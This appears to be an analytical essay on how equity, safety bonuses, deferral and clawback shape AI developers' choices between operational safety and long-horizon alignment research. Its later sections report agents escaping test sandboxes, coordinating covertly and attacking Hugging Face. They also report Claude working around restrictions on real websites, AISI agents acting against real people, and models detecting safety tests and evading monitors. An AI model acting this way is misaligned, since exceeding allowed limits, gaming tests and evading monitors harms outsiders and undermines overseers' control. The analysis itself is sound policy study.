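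Shares also give evaluators a reason to prevent disasters, but only to the extent that the company would pay for the harm, and an evaluator can't lose more than the shares are worth. If releasing the model in the example carried a 1% chance of an accident that destroyed the company, the evaluator's expected loss would be $10,000, which is less than the $30,000 cost of a delay. The evaluator would be better off financially with a release, even if the accident would kill people who have no connection with the company. If the chance were 5%, the expected loss would be $50,000, and the evaluator would be better off with a delay. The effect of equity therefore depends on the risk that the evaluator is supposed to be measuring.

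Paying evaluators in cash would not make them independent, because they would still want to keep their jobs and their colleagues' respect, and delaying an important product could put both at risk. Workers at two BP refineries mostly cited blame and retaliation when explaining why incidents went unreported. For a developer, paying in cash would matter less than not sidelining people who raise concerns.

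Equity can give an employer more power over people who want to speak out. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the requirement and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. A company can also threaten to withhold cash, but salary it has already paid is much harder to take back.

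Developers may object that paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would make it harder to hire good ones. Many people join a fast-growing company for its shares. Someone who could earn $244 million of stock in another role would want a great deal of cash to give it up, but few evaluators could earn that much. A young company may also need to save its cash, although this objection is weaker after a successful listing. Anthropic raised about $79 billion before costs by selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each.

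Another difficulty is deciding who counts as an evaluator. The people who run the tests usually advise the executives who decide on releases. Paying only the testers in cash would make their advice more trustworthy, but the executives would still have a conflict of interest. Extending the rule to everyone with a say over releases would include the chief executive, which no large developer seems likely to accept.

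Anthropic says that the trustees who choose most of its directors should be "financially disinterested", and the special shares that give them this power have no economic value. An older precedent is the American rule that bars auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit. Both arrangements apply to people outside management. An employee who tests models depends on the company for a living, as an auditor does to some extent, and would need protection from dismissal as well as a different form of pay.

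A fixed cash salary would at least avoid the distortions of a bonus for completed tests, because it pays the same for a week spent on a routine check as for a week spent investigating why a model gave a strange answer.

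## Whether a safety bonus would draw an AI developer away from long-horizon research

A yearly safety bonus would draw a developer away from long-horizon research only if the measures a board could base the bonus on favoured operational safety, the bonus or the target behind it mattered to executives, and those executives controlled how the company divides its safety resources. Any harm from the shift would depend on what the lost research was worth. Most of the evidence comes from what developers have done without a safety bonus, so it can show whether these conditions exist but not what a bonus would do.

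### Do the payable measures favour operational safety?

| Measure | What it rewards | How soon it moves | How an executive could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | Money spent, whatever it buys | Within a quarter | Relabel other work as safety |
| Safety staff | Hiring and transfers | Within months | Transfer people on paper |
| Share of computing power | Safety work that uses a lot of computing | Within weeks | Run more monitors, or pause other work |
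| Incident counts | Fewer recorded incidents | At once | Look less closely, or reclassify incidents |
| Evaluation scores | Better results for the next model | With each release | Train a more capable model, or train for the test |
| Audit findings | Closing known problems | Within months | Narrow the audit, or close findings on paper |
| Research output | Papers or completed milestones | Within months to a year | Split papers, or choose easy milestones |

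Every measure in the table can change within a year, as an annual bonus requires. Spending, staff and computing power aren't specifically operational measures, though, because they can go to either operational or long-horizon safety work.

Computing power looks like the best of these inputs. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Dean and Larsen are more cautious. They argue that the first step of their disclosure scheme, a database in which each company logs its own workloads, would not be robust enough on its own to verify a slowdown. They think further auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, the error would be about as large as the entire share that Anthropic reported using for safety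 in one week of July 2026.

Measuring safety as a share of computing power can also favor monitoring over research, because monitoring can use far more computing. OpenAI introduced a monitoring system in August 2026 that adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power for research and development, of which 6 go to safety. If it puts half of the other 94 units under a monitor like OpenAI's, it adds 9.4 units of monitoring. Counting that as safety raises the share from 6% to 14% without any more safety research. Without the monitoring, pausing training that uses 30 of the 94 units would raise the share to 8.6%. An executive who had to raise the share by December would probably do it through monitoring.

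Incident counts favour the present even more strongly, and they encourage the under-reporting that investigators found at refineries. They also depend on what the company decides to call an incident. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of AI safety. One item is a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed cases of its model Claude hacking outsiders to a "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back. Nothing suggests that anyone's pay influenced it, but if a bonus depended on the number of misalignment incidents, the choice between those two descriptions could affect the pay of the people making it.

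Evaluation scores are the most natural target for a safety bonus, but some of them reward neither kind of safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score per model. This score is the first principal component, the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings match, and −100% means the most capable models did worst on safety.

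| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
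| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark did. An executive with a bonus for raising TruthfulQA scores could have earned it by training a larger model, which the company wanted anyway. A bonus for reducing sycophancy would have been harder to earn this way, because more capable models were more sycophantic.

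The formula used to measure a subject matters as well as the subject. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, one standard measure of calibration, root-mean-square calibration error, had a 20% correlation with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. But a yearly bonus would depend on comparing this year's model with last year's, and across models the Brier score mostly measures accuracy.

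These correlations come from models more than two years old and may have changed since. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline on the *AI safety* page of the news site AIAIAI.FYI. A better score could therefore mean that the model had become better at recognising the test.

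One weakness of audit findings as a bonus measure is that their absence is hard to interpret. Anthropic checked whether a sample of its training data and rewards matched the values it wants Claude to have. The process found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. That decision was probably sensible, but outsiders would have had good reason to doubt it if executives had been earning a bonus for a low number of findings.

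### Can a board set a target for research?

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the closest any developer has come to publishing a list of safety targets that bonuses could be paid for meeting. It sets dated goals, which the company hopes will act as a "forcing function" to make departments work together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a research goal in February 2026 to build an internal method for getting around the filters that stop people using Claude to develop chemical or biological weapons. By January 2027, the method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed and warned that progress on a research problem is hard to predict.

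The project finished in October. When the company tried the automated system on eight questions and three generations of filter, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations. So a board can set a research target with a deadline and a test that is difficult to fake. But this project took less than eight months and improved the protection of current models, so it counts as operational safety as defined here.

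The roadmap's alignment goal was harder to define precisely. It included using "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave, to test Anthropic's arguments that its own models are aligned. The company did some of this testing, but less than it had intended. On 19 October 2026 it retired the whole goal while it considered which goals would be most effective for alignment. The five remaining goals were a broad programme of security improvements, automated investigation of attacks, monitoring of the company's own AI development, and two policy proposals. The last of their deadlines was less than nine months away.

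Anthropic's roadmap is fairly strong evidence that measurable targets lean toward operational work, because the company had no obvious reason to prefer short projects but ended up with them. The roadmap is not evidence that Anthropic did less alignment research, since a company can fund work for which it has no target. But an executive whose bonus depended on the roadmap's targets would have had less reason to fund such work.

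### Is the bonus large enough to matter?

A safety bonus is almost certainly too small to sway founders, because their shares are worth so much more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% as the market opened when the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it was delaying the training of its next model. At the offer price, a rise of that size adds about $1.3 billion to even the smallest founder stake. The shares may have risen for other reasons, and one morning's trading is a poor guide to how investors would treat a longer delay. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Founders' shares could therefore encourage safety work or discourage it, but either way they are a much stronger incentive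 than a bonus.

Founders' convictions may matter more than either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. His examples elsewhere include strict biological safeguards, the delay of a model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees that these choices were costly but thinks that other considerations forced some of them. Founders who would give up revenue for safety don't need a bonus to care about it, but they may have firm views about which safety work matters, and those views could favour either long-horizon or shorter-term research.

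However, founders are a small minority of decision-makers. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees and, according to former employees and others familiar with the company, has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. A bonus could mean much more to a vice-president who joined last year than to a founder, particularly at a developer whose shares have already made most of their gains. Nobody has published the pay of managers at that level, so it is hard to say how much more.

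The best reason to take a small bonus seriously is Holmström's point that people respond to indicators as well as to money. Anthropic's public roadmap doesn't mention pay, yet the company credits an earlier set of published safety commitments with coordinating work across departments. If targets produce most of the effect without pay, a safety bonus will matter mainly through which targets the board chooses. A badly chosen target could then displace research even if the payment were trivial.

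### Do executives decide the split?

OpenAI's executives evidently controlled how much computing power its best-known long-horizon research team got. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to do the alignment work for which it pledged 20% of its computing power. According to Fortune (2024), which cited half a dozen people familiar with the team, leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team never got close to 20%. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

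The pledge would have been hard to enforce even if a bonus had depended on it. Quartz reports one person's account that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. It was also unclear who would receive the computing power. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, written in the month of the announcement, Shapira took the pledge as a promise to the Superalignment team, but OpenAI later described it as a commitment to AI safety. The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by 2023, so its share of the total shrank as OpenAI's supply grew. A tenfold increase in supply would reduce that share from 20% to 2%.

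On the broader reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise by spending the computing power on release tests and monitoring while leaving Superalignment short of it. There is no evidence that it did. When Leike left, he complained that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). His mention of processes suggests that operational safety had suffered too. The episode shows that executives can deprive long-horizon research of resources, but they seem to have done so in favor of products rather than other safety work.

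Anthropic's roadmap has a closer example of quick safety work displacing slower safety work. In April 2026 the company began two "moonshot" security projects, a prototype of a research environment cut off from outside networks and a way to verify that an answer came from a particular model. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline for the first phase, it moved the deadline to 30 September to put the resources into ordinary security improvements, which it said would bring greater safety benefits. Anthropic had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might exist.

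Anthropic made this choice with no known bonus involved, and its reasons may well have been good. The choice also did little harm, because in October the company reported that it had broadly met the first phase's goals. But a bonus for completed security improvements would encourage exactly this kind of decision, and Anthropic only had to change a date on a web page to make it.

Later in 2026 both companies increased their safety effort, mainly by cutting back work on more capable models. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and in November it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, says the larger group was going to projects focused on alignment. OpenAI stopped one type of training on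 its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

These moves weaken the argument that a safety bonus would displace long-horizon research. In the three-task example, the full cost of extra operational work comes out of research only when the board fixes the total safety budget. In 2026 the total was growing, though that growth may not continue. Amodei describes the delay as lasting at least six weeks, not as a permanent change in priorities.

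No developer has said how much of its safety computing goes to research that may take years to produce results, so outsiders could not tell whether a new bonus had changed the proportion. Anthropic, for example, spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, by Epoch AI's reading of press reports. At the 6% share that Anthropic later measured, safety would have used about $250 million of that, but the published figures don't show how the safety work was divided.

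Executives also don't decide alone what a company researches. In their 2024 review of safety papers, Delaney and colleagues attributed companies' research choices to three incentives: reputation, regulation and how useful the research makes the product. The largest category by far (39% of the papers) was better use of human feedback in training, which has an obvious commercial benefit. These incentives apply whatever the executives' bonus plan contains, so a safety bonus might reward executives for choices they would have made anyway.

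Researchers have some power because they can leave. Fortune (2024) named eight more departures from OpenAI's long-term safety work after Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported another group of resignations from OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. The threat of losing such people may deter an executive from cutting their work. At OpenAI, that threat wasn't enough to get the researchers the chips, and their departures left the company with fewer people to do the research.

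### The case for more operational work

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

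In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, had a similar failure during its own tests. Its agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design. It reported the incident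 in August and had resumed most evaluations by the start of October.

Each of these failures involved systems that existed at the time, and each organisation could respond within weeks. A bonus for secure test environments would have paid executives for badly needed work. A study of how models represent goals, due to finish in 2031, would not have kept the agents off the internet. Anyone who thinks developers still neglect basic precautions could reasonably accept some loss of long-horizon research in return for better precautions.

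The Hugging Face break-in also suggests that neglecting a research topic can do harm. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues included multi-agent safety, the study of risks that arise when AI systems interact, as a category in their review. They found no papers on it, although DeepMind had published work on interactions between agents more generally, and they didn't expect companies to gain much more incentive to study it. At the time, the subject must have seemed like something that could wait. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack. Earlier research might not have prevented it, since better isolation was the more obvious remedy.

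### The case for protecting research

Monitoring was a common response to the 2026 incidents, and it may be getting less effective. Typically, one AI model watches another, reading both its actions and the written reasoning it uses to plan. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

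Suppose a board bases executive bonuses on the percentage of agents that the company monitors. The company could reach 100% and pay the full bonus every year while its monitors caught fewer and fewer of the actions they were meant to stop. The institute says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Finding a replacement will take research, and the monitoring target would give executives no reason to fund it.

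How much harm a shift would do therefore depends on whether the methods that work on current models will keep working on much more capable ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems but accuses Amodei of assuming that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough. Amodei's essay is less one-sided than that, since it also says that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it, which is the aim of interpretability research. The two disagree mostly about how hard the remaining problems are, which no current evaluation can settle.

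Fast AI progress makes it harder to separate short-horizon research from long-horizon research. Anthropic's roadmap says that, as soon as early 2027, AI systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include AI. Suppose a safety project needs eight years at today's pace, and AI makes the work four times faster after the first year. The project would finish in 2.75 years, soon enough to affect a three-year share award but too late for an annual bonus.

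But faster AI progress also means that the systems the research is for will arrive sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing capabilities growth because risk prevention needs time to keep up. If the dangerous systems arrive in two years, a project that takes 2.75 years will finish too late, and the company should have started earlier or put its effort into safeguards. An executive might also decide to wait until AI can do the research cheaply. That would be risky, because somebody would need a way to judge whether the AI's safety research was sound, and developing that method is also long-horizon research.

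Gan's model gives some support to starting early. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety work near the beginning reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Committing resources before anyone knows which safety technology will work has little downside in the model, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. But Gan treats safety knowledge as a single stock, so we can't tell from the results how much of the effort should go to long-horizon research.

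The two kinds of work also help each other, which makes a shift less damaging. AISI learned from its routine pre-release tests that models were becoming harder to monitor. Research also sometimes produces practical benefits early. While building the prototype for its moonshot on verifying answers, Anthropic began adding digital signatures to its internal model traffic, and by October these had caught one rare, harmless fault. All of its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include interpretability results.

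A bonus for operational work could even increase research, as in one version of the three-task example. But researchers would still have to follow up on what the tests reveal, and a bonus for completed evaluations pays nothing for the months they might spend explaining a strange result.

### Which conditions hold

Most measures that a bonus could be tied to favour operational safety over long-horizon research, and Anthropic's difficulty in setting an alignment goal suggests that better-written bonus terms won't easily change this. Evaluation scores are the exception, because some may reward capability rather than either kind of safety work.

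The bonus is too small to matter financially to founders. It is unknown whether it would matter to the managers below them, or how much a target would influence either group once the board made it official.

Executives clearly can move chips and staff away from research, but there is no evidence that operational safety has been the usual reason. OpenAI's long-horizon team seems to have lost out to products, and the only documented move from slower to faster safety work, at Anthropic, was brief and may have been justified.

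It is also unknown whether such a shift would make AI less safe overall. After the incidents of 2026, some extra operational work was probably worth a modest loss of research. AISI's results make a large or lasting loss look much more dangerous, because the methods that operational safety relies on may need replacing within a few years. The risk is greatest at a developer whose safety budget has stopped growing, because extra operational work would have to take money from research, and whose senior managers hold little equity, because a bonus would matter more to them.

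## Deferred pay, vesting and clawback

Companies usually pay annual bonuses within months of the year's end, before anybody can know how that year's decisions will turn out. To keep the money at risk for longer, a board can hold back part of a bonus (deferral) and cancel that part if problems emerge (malus). It can also take back money the executive has already received (clawback) or pay in shares that vest years later. A bonus bank combines deferral and malus in a running account.

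| Device | Why the executive looks further ahead | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vesting | The shares' value depends on the price years later | The executive can sell once they vest, so the price around that date matters most |
| Deferral with malus | Later harm can cost the executive the unpaid part | Harm may surface after the last payment, or the board may not act |
| Clawback | The risk continues after payment | Money is hard to recover, and contracts may cover only certain events |
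| Bonus bank | A bad year reduces what the bank still holds from good years | An executive with little left in the bank has little to lose |

In theory, clawback has the furthest reach of these measures. But Assel (2020) points out in *Remuneration for Sustainable Value Creation*, a dissertation on deferred bonuses, that the usual trigger is an error in the company's accounts. A dangerous AI model would not trigger clawback unless the contract provided for it.

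All four devices work only if the timing of pay affects what executives do. Two studies of share awards are a better test of this than the surveys of budget-linked bonuses could be.

### Evidence from vesting dates

Comparing companies with short and long vesting periods would have the same weakness as the surveys, since a board that expects few good projects may choose a short period. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) instead looks at the quarter in which shares and options vest. Companies mostly fix those dates when they make the award, and many awards take three to five years to vest in full. When a large block vests therefore depends on decisions made years earlier, and probably not on the projects available at the time.

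The study covers 26,724 company quarters and uses pay data from 2006 to 2010. No shares or options vested in 62% of the quarters. When the value of vesting shares and options was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more of their shares, and growth in research and capital spending slowed. The slowdown equalled 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets, or about $1.8 million a year for a company of median size. Growth in research spending alone also slowed. Companies were more likely to issue good news about future earnings in quarters when more shares and options vested, and chief executives' sales clustered just after such news.

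Boards are unlikely to have timed the vesting dates to coincide with a shortage of good projects, because they would have had to predict that shortage to the quarter, years ahead. The result also held when Edmans and colleagues counted only awards at least two years old. The chief executives may have been cutting waste, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The researchers found no improvement in other costs, which a general drive for efficiency might have produced, but they could not observe what the lost projects were worth. Edmans (2019) acknowledges in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that it is difficult to show that such cuts destroy long-term value.

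The study shows that executives invest less when shares are about to vest, which supports the case for long vesting periods. It gives weaker support to the other argument for them, that equity not yet due to vest discourages damaging cuts. The average chief executive had $5.7 million of such equity, but the amount had no clear effect on investment.

The second study, Ladika and Sautner's *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (2020), uses a change in American accounting rules. FAS 123-R, a standard adopted in December 2004, made companies count stock options as a cost, including unvested options they had already granted. Companies could avoid the charge on these older options by letting them vest immediately. The study covers 723 companies that did so. The early vesting reduced their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity by 78%.

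The new standard applied from each company's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. Companies whose year ended between June and December therefore had to comply earlier than those whose year ended between January and May. Most had chosen their year-end long before, for reasons unrelated to their prospects in 2005, so which deadline a company faced was close to random. Ladika and Sautner could test whether each group cut investment in the year when its deadline made early vesting attractive.

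Investment fell by $14 million at the median company that brought vesting forward, and it fell further where the chief executive's horizon had shortened more. These companies then reported higher earnings. Over the following year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

The evidence is weaker for research than for investment as a whole. Ladika and Sautner report cuts to both research and capital spending in their published study, but in a 2014 draft the fall in research spending was not statistically significant. In that draft, they also found cuts only at companies that faced little competition, and mainly at those that few financial analysts followed. Leading AI developers face intense competition and attract a lot of attention, so vesting dates may affect their investment less. However, analysts watch revenue more closely than safety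 research and might not notice cuts to it.

These are better tests of causation than asking managers how they divide their time. But they concern chief executives' shares, so they don't directly show that delaying a cash bonus would have the same effect.

### A bonus bank over three years

In a bonus bank, the company adds each year's award to the executive's account, pays out part of the balance and leaves the rest there. A bad year produces a negative award. In this example, the company pays out half the balance every year.

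| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance from last year | $0 | $600,000 | $800,000 |
| This year's award | $1.2 million | $1 million | −$600,000 |
| Balance before payment | $1.2 million | $1.6 million | $200,000 |
| Payment | $600,000 | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Balance kept in the bank | $600,000 | $800,000 | $100,000 |

Perhaps the first award was high because the executive released a model before the security work was finished, and the negative award in year 3 followed a serious breach. An ordinary bonus plan can't pay less than zero, so it would pay $2.2 million over the three years. The bonus bank pays $1.5 million and holds another $100,000, so the breach costs the executive $600,000. The arrangement also discourages some of the manipulation that worried Jensen, because moving a sale from January to December raises one award and lowers the next.

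If the award in year 3 had been −$2 million, the balance would have fallen to −$1.2 million. The executive would then have to earn $1.2 million in new awards before receiving anything, and might prefer to resign. If the breach were discovered only in year 6, after the executive had left with the remaining balance, it would cost the executive nothing.

Morgan Stanley, UBS and other companies have adopted bonus banks, but Assel describes the evidence of their effect on behaviour as limited. Companies often combine delay with the threat of losing the money, because withholding a bonus is easier than recovering one already paid. This makes it hard to tell from their records which of the two affects behaviour.

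The dissertation uses experiments to separate them. One tests whether delay makes managers more willing to choose an investment that helps the company later but reduces their own bonus now. An executive deciding whether to fund long-horizon safety research faces much the same choice. A second experiment varies delay and the threat of loss independently, and measures the quantity and quality of people's work. A third examines risk-taking when people receive a delayed bonus only if they meet later targets. Such targets could backfire, because someone about to miss one may take more risk to save the bonus.

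Unlike company records, experiments can isolate the effect of delaying pay, but it is harder for them to reproduce a career in which a competitor may offer to replace whatever an executive gives up by leaving.

### What a delayed award is worth

*Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, an economic model of bank employees, describes the basic trade-off. If the employer waits to pay, it learns more about how the work turned out, but the employee values the money less.

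Deferral can greatly reduce an award's value to an executive. If an executive discounts future money at 10% a year, has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, and would lose the award by leaving, each year of waiting multiplies its value by 0.85/1.10, a loss of about 23%. If executives who leave keep the award, only the discounting applies, and the loss is about 9% a year.

| Award due in | Value today if leavers lose it | Value today if leavers keep it |
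|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 77% | 91% |
| 4 years | 36% | 68% |
| 5 years | 28% | 62% |
| 7 years | 16% | 51% |

To give the executive an award worth $1 million today, a company would have to promise about $3.6 million in five years if executives who leave lose the award, but only $1.6 million if they keep it.

Companies have good reason to make executives forfeit their awards if they leave, because it persuades them to stay. In related research on the same accounting change, Ladika, Sautner and a co-author found that more chief executives left voluntarily once their options had vested early. But forfeiture does little to lengthen an executive's horizon. An executive with a 15% chance of leaving each year has a 56% chance of leaving within five years, and one who already plans to leave in two years has no stake in what happens in the fifth year.

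A company could let executives keep their awards when they leave but cancel the awards if harm comes to light. Promising deferred pay would then cost less, and former executives would still have money at risk after their successors took over. Such pay would have given the plant managers at Texas City, who served only briefly, a reason to care about maintenance problems that surfaced after they left.

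Deferral can also make the penalty for a rare disaster large enough to matter. In the earlier example, halving a 2% yearly risk of a major accident was worth only $10,000 a year to a manager who stood to lose one $1 million bonus. If the company held every bonus for five years, the manager would have five bonuses outstanding. Even if managers who leave forfeit their unpaid bonuses, the five are worth about $2.5 million today, so halving the risk is worth about $25,000. Raising profit by one point still adds $25,000 to the bonus, but that money arrives five years late and is worth less than $7,000 today. The manager now gains more from halving the risk than from raising profit by a point, provided that the board would cancel all five bonuses after an accident.

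### Bankers' pay after the financial crisis

The largest test of deferral has been in banking, where regulators blamed bonuses for some of the risk-taking that led to the 2008 crisis. British rules at first required banks to defer part of the bonuses of important staff for at least three years. *CP16/24* (2024), a consultation paper from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reports that a parliamentary commission later recommended deferring a substantial part of pay for up to ten years, and that in 2015 the regulators settled on seven years for senior managers. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks' conduct, the 2015 rules also allowed clawback for seven years after an award, or ten for senior managers if an investigation was under way.

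In October 2025 the regulators reduced the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone the rules cover. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) gives several reasons. Its analysis showed that banks had discovered 70% of bad outcomes within four years of the decisions that caused them, but less than half within three. Most other countries had shorter deferral periods, and British banks had complained that they struggled to recruit from abroad and from technology companies. Long deferral also seemed to have encouraged banks to pay more in fixed salary, which they can't cancel when something goes wrong.

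The new rules leave much less money at risk in the later years. For a senior manager with a £1 million bonus, the old rules required a bank to defer at least £600,000 and pay it between the third and seventh years. The new rules require it to defer £468,000, and payments can start in the first year. If the bank paid in equal yearly instalments and discovered misconduct after three and a half years, it would have £480,000 left to cancel under the old rules and £117,000 under the new ones. It could still try to claw back what it had already paid. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks to freeze payments during an investigation, but that helps only if the investigation starts before the payments are made.

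The length of deferral may matter less than whether firms ever cancel the deferred pay. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that in 80% of cases where banks cancelled some employees' deferred pay after a failure, no senior manager lost any pay. British banks must now consider reducing the pay of more senior people who were responsible, but they have considerable freedom to decide what is reasonable.

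Bankers could also escape a penalty by changing jobs, because a new employer would often compensate them for the deferred pay they gave up. The regulators issued rules on these buy-outs in 2016, which they could do because they supervise the whole industry. An AI developer that deferred its executives' pay could not stop a competitor from compensating them for what they gave up by leaving.

Longer deferral also appears to have raised banks' pay costs. The longer periods that took effect in 2016 applied to some senior staff but not to others at the same banks. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), two Bank of England researchers, compared the groups at six large banks. Total pay rose more for the staff with longer deferral, as would be expected if employees value delayed pay less. Banks also reduced the share of those employees' bonuses that they deferred beyond what the rules required. The affected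 employees tended to be more senior, which could explain some of the difference in pay.

It is much less clear whether deferral made banks safer. Sakalauskaite and Harris mention some evidence that banks' risk fell when certain pay rules first took effect, but their own study did not test this. In *Bonus Caps, Deferrals and Bankers Risk-Taking*, Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan fitted a model to data on 85 American banks and used it to simulate deferring and capping bonuses. In the simulations, deferral had almost no effect on risk-taking at any of the banks, whereas caps reduced the volatility of earnings by up to 22% on average. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but they do not support the idea that paying bonuses later is enough by itself to make bankers careful.

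Compulsory deferral might increase risk. In Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's model in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, moderate deferral reliably improves risk management only if the banker has attractive alternatives elsewhere, and very long deferral always worsens it. The underlying problem, they explain on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, is that shareholders themselves want bankers to take too many risks. A bank that has to pay later can change the rest of the contract, and may reward care less than before.

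Executives at AI developers have excellent job alternatives, so the model offers some support for a moderate deferral rule. It also suggests that deferral would work better where the board itself wants more safety, and less well where a regulator imposes it on a board that wants faster releases.

### Limits for long-horizon safety research

The four-year deferral period in banking is based on records of how long past problems took to surface, and AI developers have no comparable records. The incidents of 2026 came to light quickly enough for almost any deferral period to cover them, and a board could have cancelled bonuses over poorly isolated test environments. But the consequences of neglected safety research may not appear until models are much more capable, and even then would be hard to trace to one executive's decision.

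Deferral also gives executives little reason to fund research. If one executive cancels an eight-year interpretability project and another with an identical deferred bonus continues a similar one, both receive their bonuses in full as long as neither company has a serious accident in the next four years. The executive who cancelled the project may even receive more, because it no longer reduces profit. A board can cancel pay after an accident, but it will rarely know what a cancelled project would have discovered.

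An executive who holds shares for years can benefit when successful research raises their value, but shares reward anything that makes the company more valuable. The two vesting studies measured research and capital spending together, and at an AI developer much of that spending goes on chips, data centres and training more capable models. Longer vesting might protect those investments more than safety research.

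An executive might have $10 million of shares that vest in five years and a budget that covers only one of two projects. The first would reduce the chance of a disaster that wipes out the company from 2% to 1%, which raises the expected value of the shares by about $100,000. The second would produce a more capable model and raise their expected value by 5%, or $500,000. The executive would gain more from the second project, no matter how many people outside the company the disaster would harm. Vesting after ten years instead of five would delay both gains without making the safety project the more profitable choice for the executive. Some of the executive's pay would have to depend on the safety research itself to change that.

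## Pay designs that reward long-horizon safety research

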